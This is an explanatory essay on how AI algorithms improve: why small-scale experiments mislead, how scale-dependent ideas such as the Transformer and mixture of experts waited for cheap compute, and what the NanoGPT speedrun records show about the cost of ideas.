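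The typical test has grown, but any particular test gets cheaper over time. Training GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, spent $672, or 64 to 74 times less, to train a model that matched it on HellaSwag, a benchmark that involves choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage.

Cheaper hardware explains about a factor of ten of the saving, going by the peak speed that a dollar of rent bought in each year. Karpathy also used about a third as many FLOPs as OpenAI, because he had better-filtered text and did not train on the same text many times, as OpenAI probably did. The remaining factor of 2.1 to 2.5 most likely comes from software that keeps the chips busier.

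This split is very rough. The factor of ten for hardware relies on the H100's headline speed of 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second, which the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros. At the 989 trillion that applies to ordinary training, hardware explains a factor of about 5.5, and the remainder grows to about four. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and a different guess would change the estimated FLOP saving by a factor of about three. Matching GPT-2 on one benchmark also doesn't show that a model matches it overall, and Karpathy's training text may have suited HellaSwag particularly well.

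For the price of one such run in 2019, a researcher in 2024 could try more than 60 ideas at the same scale. In the exponential example above, making a test 64 times cheaper adds about 4.2 to the net gain. But that scale is much less relevant now. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took more than 30,000 times as much compute as Karpathy's run, so an idea that does well at the size of GPT-2 XL still needs testing at much larger scales.

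### How a small test misleads

Researchers have known for years that gains often vanish when others try to reproduce them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase, training every model the same way at about 220 million parameters. Most of the changes did not improve the results. The team suspected that many depended on details of the original code or helped only on the task where they were first tried.

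Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change, using the same text and AdamW settings, and scored the models on 12 standard tests. They also trained the unmodified baseline from three different random starting points. Its average score was 48.3 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across the three runs, so a gain of 0.3 points from a single run is weak evidence that a change helps.

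When 19 changes are tested at the usual 5 percent threshold, about one of them would stand out by luck alone. Six changes beat the baseline at that threshold, but only two did after Zhao and colleagues tightened it to allow for the number of comparisons. One was Softpick, which gained 0.9 points by setting the smallest weights in attention (the step that decides how much each earlier word matters) to exactly zero. The other was HybridNorm, which moves one of the steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

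HybridNorm then failed at 3 billion parameters. All three runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500, when the numbers in the network grew out of control. The changes that did finish training at 3 billion had effects in the same direction as at 1.2 billion, but the ranking of the promising ones was almost unrelated to their ranking in the smaller model. A combination of two common changes ranked first at 3 billion, though it had been indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion.

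This matters because researchers screen changes at small sizes to save money. At $2 per chip-hour, each run at 1.2 billion parameters cost roughly $260 (eight chips for about 16 hours), and each run at 3 billion cost roughly $2,300 (16 chips for about three days). Testing all 19 changes at the larger size would cost about $44,000. Testing them all at the smaller size and promoting only the two winners would cost about $9,500, but it would have promoted one change that breaks at the larger size and dropped the combination that did best there.

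Zhao and colleagues probably judged some ideas too harshly. They did not tune the settings separately for each change, so a change that needs a different learning rate would look bad or fail to train. Hyper-Connections, which passes information between layers along several paths instead of one, scored 2 points below the baseline and broke down at 3 billion parameters. Yet Zhao and colleagues note that DeepSeek has used it in a far larger model. Their finding that most changes do not transfer is therefore most reliable for changes added to a standard recipe without further tuning.

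Too little tuning may be the main reason small tests fail. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to fit scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, sizes that other researchers had found unreliable. With only 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations at each size, they found no usable scaling law. With 64 combinations one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Details that researchers argue about more, such as how to count the parameters, made little difference.

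Small models are harder to tune because good settings are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who picks combinations at random therefore needs about 37 tries at the smaller size for a 95 percent chance of a near-best result, but only about ten at the larger size. Most researchers try only a handful of settings on a small model, even though small models need more tries. A thorough search is affordable. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, so 256 runs cost at most about $500.

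Lourie and colleagues tested their method on a question that had occupied the field for years, whether the normalization step should come before or after the main calculation in each layer. Their small, well-tuned experiments showed that putting it first works better as models grow, which developers of large models had eventually concluded too. However, a known answer is easier to find, and their largest model had only 268 million parameters. They also caution that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate the loss itself to large models. Careful small studies may therefore be much better for predicting which of two designs will work better than for predicting the size of the difference.

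Lourie and colleagues also assume that the loss reliably indicates what a model can do, as long as the training text stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found exceptions. A model with a different formula for attention weights finished with a loss only 2.4 percent above the baseline, yet scored 16 points lower on the tests. Under Moonshot's scaling law for AdamW, that difference in loss is equivalent to training with about a third less compute, which could hardly account for 16 points. The exceptions were changes to attention, so researchers working on attention have more reason to run the full set of tests.

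Small tests can also hide good ideas, and these mistakes are harder to notice because researchers rarely follow up an idea that showed no benefit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on Canon layers, small additions that pass information between neighbouring tokens. The layers cut the text needed for training by about 30 percent in models with 8 billion parameters, but their benefit was barely visible in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Other ideas gain steadily with scale, as the Transformer did over the LSTM, an older network design, in the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

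One way around this is to test an idea on artificial tasks that each isolate a single skill. Such tests revealed differences between designs that ordinary training had missed, at 100 to 1,000 times lower cost per run. But they are useful only if the skill matters in practice. Some designs were worse at combining several facts in sequence on the artificial tasks, but this gap never appeared in ordinary training because none of the models there learned to combine even two facts.

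A result may also fail to carry over to a different kind of network of the same size. The benchmark study *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two refinements to Muon. Both helped Transformers with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and using them together helped slightly more. On a network with another form of attention, the gains no longer combined. A laboratory that changes its architecture may have to repeat some of its old tests.

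### The share of compute that goes on experiments

Given these hazards, developers test repeatedly before they commit to a large run, and they use most of their research compute for work other than the final training of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or roughly 10 percent, went to the final training runs of the models it released.

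Both parts of that ratio are uncertain. The total comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years the company was spreading some of its research costs over. The largest final run was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges give a cost of $130 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour, and the high ends give $1.2 billion at $3. Even with the high figure, final runs would make up well under half of the total.

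More recent figures come from two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these totals with their own estimates for each released model.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
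| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The other 77 to 90 percent of the spending covers experiments, but also compute for generating artificial training text and for training models that the companies never released. No company has published a finer breakdown. Final runs also account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a long, carefully prepared run does. If final runs reached 35 percent utilisation and everything else 15 percent, a 10 percent share of the spending would give final runs about 21 percent of the FLOPs.

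A company that trails the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what others have shown to work. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends on a guess about one family of video models, and would fall to about 12 percent without that guess. Spending at the leading companies is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, though that figure covers serving users as well as research.

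## Old ideas that began to pay when compute became cheap

An idea is scale-dependent if its advantage grows or shrinks with the amount of compute, as the advantage of Canon layers did. If the advantage appears only in tests the inventors cannot afford, they will reasonably conclude that the idea does not work. Decades later, when compute is cheap, the same idea may easily outperform the alternatives. Several parts of today's models come from papers published between the 1970s and the 1990s, and scale dependence is one explanation for the delay in adopting them.

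### How a small test can hide a large gain

Some of a language model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest falls as a power of the compute. Suppose it falls as $C^{-a}$ with an old method and as $C^{-b}$ with a new one, and that $b$ is larger than $a$. The new method improves faster, so there is some amount of compute, $C^*$, at which the two are equal. If a developer spends $C$ on the new method, its compute-equivalent gain is

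$$\text{gain}(C) = \left(\frac{C}{C^*}\right)^{\frac{b}{a}-1}$$

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. With these values, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. A researcher with a thousandth of $C^*$ will correctly find that the new method needs 15 times as much compute as the old one, while a researcher with a thousand times $C^*$ will correctly find that it needs a fifteenth as much.

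Just above $C^*$, the new method wins by so little that hardly anyone would notice. At twice $C^*$, the gain is 1.3, which lowers the loss by about 1.4 percent under Moonshot's scaling law for AdamW. Better tuning of the baseline could easily lower the loss as much.

With plenty of compute, the same idea becomes hard to miss. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a badly written Transformer, which might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times and would still obviously win. More compute can therefore make up for some lack of judgment, since researchers no longer need much faith in an idea to see that it works.

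### The Transformer's growing lead

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A newer way of encoding each word's position reduced compute by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the curve that shapes each neuron's output, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Moving a normalization step gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 percent.

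The gains also overlapped. Four changes made since 2017 together gave a factor of 1.33, rather than the 3.55 they would have given if their effects had multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in its original car, so the test would exaggerate how much engines alone had improved.

They then trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each family, assuming the loss could not fall below 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Undoing the four newer changes lowered the Transformer's exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so those changes help by about the same factor at every size.

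The study's larger numbers depend on extrapolation. By the six-FLOP rule, the largest of these Transformers took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train. The study extrapolates to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, over 60,000 times as much.

| Change | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9 | Curves fitted to the team's runs |
| LSTM to Transformer, at a loss of 4.4 | 29 | Curves fitted to the team's runs |
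| LSTM to Transformer, at 2017 budgets | 77 | Extrapolation |
| LSTM to an early Transformer, at 2023 budgets | 352 | Extrapolation |
| Rebalancing model size and text, at 2023 budgets | 3.7 | Calculation from published formulas |
| Changes that help equally at every size | 2.6 | Ablations, plus a figure of 2 from the literature for mixture of experts |
| Total at 2023 budgets | 3,360 | Product of the three rows above |

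In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on more parameters, partly because their experiments were too small to show the best balance. The Chinchilla study of 2022 corrected this advice, finding that parameters and training text should grow together. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction gives a gain of only about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOPs, which helps explain why researchers missed it at first.

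The gains from the two scale-dependent changes, the move to the Transformer and the rebalancing, multiply to about 1,300. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains to these changes because the logarithm of 1,300 is 88 percent of the logarithm of the total, 3,360. The total is very uncertain. If the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, even with the fitted loss held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The conclusion that the two changes account for most of the progress is more robust, since it held in all of the team's checks on the exponent.

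If this is right, developers with small budgets have gained much less from research than the headline figure. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms gave perhaps a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years.

The Transformer, however, already had a large lead over older designs when trained on one machine with eight chips, so it did not have to wait for cheaper compute. An idea that depends on scale goes unused only if people cannot afford the scale at which it clearly outperforms the alternatives.

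### How long the wait lasts

Suppose a convincing test costs $R$ times the available budget, and the compute that the budget buys grows by a factor of $g$ each year. The wait in years is then

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

Barnett estimates that compute per dollar grows 1.3 times a year, so a group with a fixed budget can buy about 1.3 times as much compute each year. The compute used to train notable models has grown much faster, by about 4.1 times a year, because developers also spent more money.

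| Cost of a convincing test, relative to the budget | Wait with a constant budget | Wait if compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Increase in spending in the faster case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 years | 1.6 years | 6.5 times |
| 100 times | 18 years | 3.3 years | 43 times |
| 1,000 times | 26 years | 4.9 years | 280 times |
| 100,000 times | 44 years | 8.2 years | 12,000 times |

With a constant budget, the wait is about five times as long as with a budget that grows 280-fold within five years, but few ideas or laboratories have a sponsor who will increase spending that much. A group with a constant budget also falls further behind the leading developers, by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If others demand evidence from models as large as the latest ones, that group will never catch up.

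The longer wait is realistic for the late twentieth century. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that microprocessor performance rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, which works out to 26 percent a year.

### Backpropagation and convolutional networks

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the gradient for every parameter in a network with many layers. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule. Hooker traces it to 1963, and other researchers published versions in 1974, 1976 and 1985.

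Early neural networks could not have used gradient descent. Their neurons were either on or off, so a small change in a parameter usually changed nothing, leaving a gradient of zero. Binary neurons were attractive because they required no multiplication. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, argues that they kept people from thinking about gradients at all, and that smooth neurons became practical only in the 1980s, when workstations could do floating-point arithmetic quickly. On this account, hardware affected which ideas people had as well as which ones they could test.

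A convolutional network detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image, so it needs far fewer parameters than a network that learns each position separately. Kunihiko Fukushima published one in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. It had 9,760 parameters and took three days to train on a Sun workstation with a 16.67 MHz processor, according to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*. At one FLOP per clock cycle, which is generous, training used at most about 4 × 10¹² FLOPs.

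That is below the roughly 10¹³ FLOPs at which the fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross. The curves are unreliable so far below the sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested, but taken literally, they mean that a researcher with that workstation would have found the Transformer worse than the LSTM.

The convincing test of convolutional networks came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. Their entry, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

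AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics processing units (GPUs) designed for video games. At their peak speed of about 1.6 trillion FLOPs per second each, training took at most 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, some 350,000 times the limit for the 1989 run. The necessary increase was probably smaller, since a smaller network might also have convinced people. At a growth rate of 1.3 times a year, a 350,000-fold increase would have taken nearly 50 years, but it took 23.

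GPUs account for much of the difference. They do many simple calculations at once, which suits the matrix multiplications in neural networks, whereas an ordinary processor spends much of its time moving numbers to and from memory. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats, and that a 2013 paper reported doing the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

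Cheap compute was necessary, but other things were also missing in 1989:

- **Labelled images.** The contest supplied about 1.2 million training images, which its organizers had collected from the web and paid people online to label. Earlier collections had only tens of thousands.
- **A faster neuron.** AlexNet's neurons output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. In a small test, a network of these neurons learned six times faster than one with the older type. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise.
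- **Protection against memorizing.** They trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. They also switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers at each step, a technique called dropout. Without dropout, the network memorized its training images too closely.
- **Software.** They wrote their own GPU code for the central calculation. In the late 1980s, LeCun recalled, researchers had to write backpropagation themselves in Fortran or C.

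In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues called the labelled dataset the essential missing ingredient. They also recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks. People who thought the approach could not work resisted even good results.

A later experiment suggests how much the small fixes mattered. xskill's *Deep Neural Nets*, a summary of the work, says that Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. Before adding any data, he cut its errors on the test images from about 80 to about 30 with modern techniques, including dropout and the newer neuron. None of these changes needed a large model, but 50 experiments would have taken 150 days on the original workstation and take only 75 minutes on the laptop. Cheap compute therefore made large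 networks possible and also let researchers find the fixes through trial and error.

### Mixture of experts

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixture of experts in 1991. Their model had several small networks, the experts, and another network that learned which expert to use for each input. They tested it on vowel recognition, and the experts learned to handle different parts of the task.

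Today's language models use mixtures of experts for a different purpose, to add parameters without adding much arithmetic. A small part of the network, the router, sends each token to a few experts and skips the rest. In 1991 every expert trained on every example, so the method saved no compute. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built language models with thousands of experts, only a few of which worked on each input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 3 percent of its parameters for any one token, so training it took about 3 percent of the FLOPs that a conventional model of the same size would have needed.

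This design only makes sense for a developer who has enough text to fill a huge model but too little compute to run all of it for each token, and nobody was in that position in 1991. It also requires enough memory to hold all the experts, even though most are idle at any moment. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 40 H100s before any training began. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little. Gundlach and colleagues left mixture of experts out of their experiments partly because such problems make it hard to measure at small scale.

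Estimates of the gain differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several comparisons and settled on a factor of at most 2, the same at every scale. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. If the gain does grow with compute, scale-dependent ideas account for a larger share of progress than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

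Mixture of experts took about 26 years to become useful for large language models, but it is a weaker example of a dormant idea than that delay suggests. Following the 1991 paper exactly would not save compute, even on today's computers. Later researchers had to invent the sparse version that does, and they had no reason to do so until running whole models took too much compute.

### Chips, software and the hardware lottery

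The waiting-time formula assumes that a FLOP costs the same for every idea, which is rarely true. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She applies the Anna Karenina principle, which says that an idea needs many things to go right and fails if any one of them is missing.

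One of her examples is the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered many of the same principles about a century later. In the 1980s several groups built special computers for artificial intelligence, but most of those that went into use suited programs that reasoned with logical rules, then the mainstream approach, and were a poor match for neural networks.

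Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors, but GPUs handle its unusual operations badly. If such a design reaches 1 percent of a chip's peak speed where a standard network reaches 25 percent, each test costs 25 times as much, which adds 12 years to the wait for a group with a constant budget.

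Chip makers design for models that already sell because developing a new chip is slow and expensive. Hooker reports that it typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, and that the chip pays off only if people will use it for more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for the Transformer could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion.

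Researchers can respond by changing the idea to fit the chip, as Muon's developers did when they built its central step from matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. Researchers can also try to change the chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, because this creates customers for it. That is more realistic for a large company than for a university group.

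Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The capsule network, for example, may be a weaker design. Neural networks are the strongest evidence for her argument because the hardware eventually changed and people could see the result.

### Waiting for data

If a shortage of labelled images held back convolutional networks, missing data may have held back other ideas too. The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued this in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016). For six famous results, he looked at how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

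| Result | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| IBM Watson's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Near-human image classification by GoogLeNet | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
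| Atari games at human level | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
| Average | | 18 years | Under 3 years |

Wissner-Gross concluded that many important algorithms already exist in the literature but lack the right data. His comparison of the ages of algorithms and datasets favours data, because he dates each algorithm from its first publication, though the system that succeeded used a later variant. He also sometimes dates the data from its latest update. Watson's material included Wikipedia, which was ten years old in 2011, and dating Wikipedia from its launch would raise the average age of the datasets to about four years.

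The six results are also a small and unusual sample that he picked himself, and people often build a dataset because they think the methods are ready for it. Most importantly, he did not compare compute, which grows continuously and so has no publication date to put in such a table. All six systems needed a computer fast enough to run them, and that computer, like the data, became available shortly before each success. The table therefore cannot show whether data or compute was holding the algorithm back.

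### Old ideas that stayed behind

People who trace the origins of a successful model will always find old ideas in it, because they start from the success. Their findings are weak evidence of how many other old ideas would work today.

The Hopfield network of 1982 and the Boltzmann machine of 1983 offer a partial comparison with backpropagation. LeCun's history of the early 1980s lists them alongside it. Both used binary neurons and attracted great interest. They have had as much cheap compute available since then as backpropagation has, but developers do not use either to train today's large language models.

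The LSTM is a clearer case because researchers have measured it at several scales. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, and for years it was a leading design for language, with the data, software and GPUs it needed. Yet in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments it fell further behind the Transformer as compute grew, so cheaper computing made it less competitive. The comparison may be unfair to the LSTM, because they found very little earlier work on how to scale it, while many researchers have spent years tuning Transformers. They accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers had also long thought a simple optimizer unsuitable for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that brought it close to Adam, the forerunner of AdamW.

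Other ideas become less useful as compute grows. Forethought describes a study of data filtering, the removal of poor text before training. Filtering improved results when compute was scarce, but the benefit shrank as compute increased, and with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. Someone who tested only on small models would therefore overrate filtering and, if the models were tiny, would also underrate the Transformer.

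A fair estimate of how many old ideas deserve another chance would require testing, on modern hardware, every method on a list made before anyone knew which ones would succeed, such as all the methods published at one conference in 1995. Zhao and colleagues' runs at 1.2 billion parameters cost $260 each, so one run for each of 1,000 ideas would cost $260,000, which is affordable. Most of the expense would be the time people spent adapting each method to a current model and tuning it. Skipping the tuning could spoil the test, as it probably did for Hyper-Connections.

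## The NanoGPT speedrun as a record of ideas and their cost

Researchers rarely publish how many hours an idea took or how many failures came before it. The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that produced Muon, is better documented than most research. Every record since May 2024 is public, along with its code, its training time and often a discussion of where the idea came from. In 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used these records to estimate where the contest's ideas came from and how much labour went into them.

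### The contest

Contestants train a language model on a machine with eight H100s until its loss reaches 3.28 on unseen text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4 percent. The fastest time wins, and contestants may change the network, the optimizer, the hyperparameters and the code that runs on the chips.

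The speedrun started from a program by Karpathy that trains a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Willison (2024) wrote on his blog that a run took 90 minutes and cost about $20 on eight A100s, the generation of chips before the H100. On H100s it took 45 minutes, according to a copy of the contest's record list at Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The April 2026 record is 81 seconds, and a run of that length costs about 36 cents at $2 per chip-hour.

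Two machines with the same chips can differ slightly in speed, so a contestant first reruns the current record on their own machine and claims only the improvement over that time. In one case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the rerun took 86.74. The new version took 86.22 on the same machine, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds to 85.58. Run times also vary by chance, so confirming a gain this small takes many runs.

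The table combines METR's figures with two contributors' accounts, the 2025 post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* and Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026).

| Date | Record time | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
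| April 2026 | 81 seconds | 33 |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | about 400 |

The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, and then contestants cut it by 20 percent in three months. Before that drop, at least one observer had concluded that the contest was finished.

### Where the ideas came from

METR's April 2026 analysis covered the first 77 records, submitted by 36 people. A researcher reviewed the code changes with the help of an AI programming assistant and classified each record by how obvious the idea was and where it came from.

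| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a faster program for computing attention | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | Extra links between distant layers, borrowed from an image network | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the contest | Muon | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to roughly the 31-fold total. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for over half of the progress and invented ones for about a seventh.

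Most of the gains also came from fairly obvious ideas. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and all the deeper changes made it about 1.5 times faster again. Record 12, for example, cut the time 30 percent by switching to a new PyTorch feature for computing attention. Building that feature took sophisticated work, but the contestant only had to adopt it.

Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. A third of the later records were inventions, but their gains were smaller. Paired Head Attention, a new variant of attention, cut training time by 3.1 percent at record 58. At record 62, a method that gives the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens cut it by 5.3 percent. METR counts this method as an invention, though it combines a 2017 technique with a recent idea from DeepSeek.

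Whether an idea was imported or invented is therefore a matter of judgment, and a judge who does not know an earlier paper will mistake a rediscovery for an invention. Muon counts as an invention despite earlier work on orthogonalizing updates. The imported ideas also had an advantage because contestants added most of them at the start, when the program was slow and could be sped up the most.

### The price of a 1 percent gain

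In a second study, published in July, METR estimated the labour behind all 82 records up to April 2026 so that it could compare AI agents with humans on the same task. It estimated that the 33-fold speedup took about 1,650 hours, which is less than one person's working year. At $150 an hour, that labour would cost roughly $250,000.

Speedups became more expensive over time. The first $50,000 or so, spent on the records up to number 19 in January 2025, produced a 14-fold speedup at about $200 for each 1 percent. The remaining $200,000 produced a further 2.3-fold speedup, from 188.5 to 81 seconds. That equals about 84 successive cuts of 1 percent, at about $2,400 each. METR rounds this to $2,500, or 16 hours of work.

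The price therefore rose about twelvefold around record 19. METR's explanation is that the early contestants were catching up with published research, so the contest's costs leave out the hours others had already spent inventing and testing those ideas. Once contestants had used up most of those ideas, they had to pay for finding new ones as well as implementing them. The true cost of the early gains was much higher than $200, so the jump reflects how much contestants had been saving by borrowing, rather than research in general becoming twelve times harder in January 2025.

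After the jump, the hours of work needed for a 1 percent gain stayed roughly the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. If ideas get harder to find, the hours should have risen. METR's estimate implies that β, the exponent for the harder-to-find effect, was close to zero. Since $r$ is $\lambda$ divided by β, the returns to research effort would then be far above the estimates for chess programs, computer vision or the American economy. METR doubts that the hours would stay flat over a wider range, and even the flat trend it found depends on how well it measured them.

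### What two contributors remembered

METR interviewed two people who had together set 25 of the records and asked how long six of those records had taken. The second-to-last column shows the hours divided by the percentage gain.

| Record | Cut in time | Hours, with the contributor's range | Hours per 1% | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 | About 20 hours of looking at data before a promising idea appeared |
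| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 | Tuning a method from a paper |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 | Tuning a one-line change from a paper |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 | Reading about batch sizes, then many experiments |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 | Reworking an old idea |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 | Trying about 30 ideas, most of which failed |

The six records took 142 hours and add up to 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. Individual records ranged from 4 to 53 hours per 1 percent, so the average is a poor guide to the next record's figure.

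The two contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tinkered for about 20 hours before finding the idea that led to a record. Once an idea worked, turning it into a record was usually fast, and one late record took ten minutes. Neither contributor thought they found gains faster with experience. Their tools and intuition had improved, but fewer ideas remained.

METR's figure of 142 hours leaves out a lot of time. One contributor estimated that he also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. If other contributors did the same, the actual time could be about twice METR's figure. METR also could not interview people who tried for months and never set a record.

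The two contributors each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records. They usually experimented on a single chip and rented all eight only for the final tests. For the contributor with 18 records, $3,000 is about $170 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of labour. One of the two told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR therefore left compute out of its estimates.

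This is good evidence about the speedrun, where a full-size test costs less than a dollar. A contestant can try an idea at the final scale, while a developer of large models would pay about $180,000 for one run the size of Moonlight. A few thousand dollars was also enough for the two contributors, and anyone whose idea needed more would be unlikely to appear among the record-holders.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives advice that suits such cheap tests. The contestant who wrote it came up with most of the changes it describes. He started by trying to predict whether an idea would work, but found it better to ask only whether it was plausible, test it quickly and learn from the result. He also warns that reading papers and applying them leads a contestant to the same ideas as everyone else. He preferred to study what the model got right or wrong on particular pieces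 of text, such as a web address that it predicted perfectly the second time it appeared. If he is right, crowding hurts a field partly because everyone looks for ideas in the same place.

### What a language model estimated

METR had no interviews for the other 76 records, so it gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, each record's code changes and discussions. The model estimated how long one experienced engineer would have needed for the research, programming and experiments. METR warned it that a finished solution makes the work look easier than it was, and gave it example estimates, from half an hour for changing one number to 35 hours or more for a real invention.

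The model estimated an average of 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1 percent. METR obtained two estimates for each record, one from the whole change and one from its separate steps. Their correlation was 0.88, but this shows only that the model was consistent. Its estimates were only weakly related to the hours that contributors remembered spending. For record 46, the model estimated about 7 hours and the contributor 40, because most of his work had been reading and experiments that left little trace in the code.

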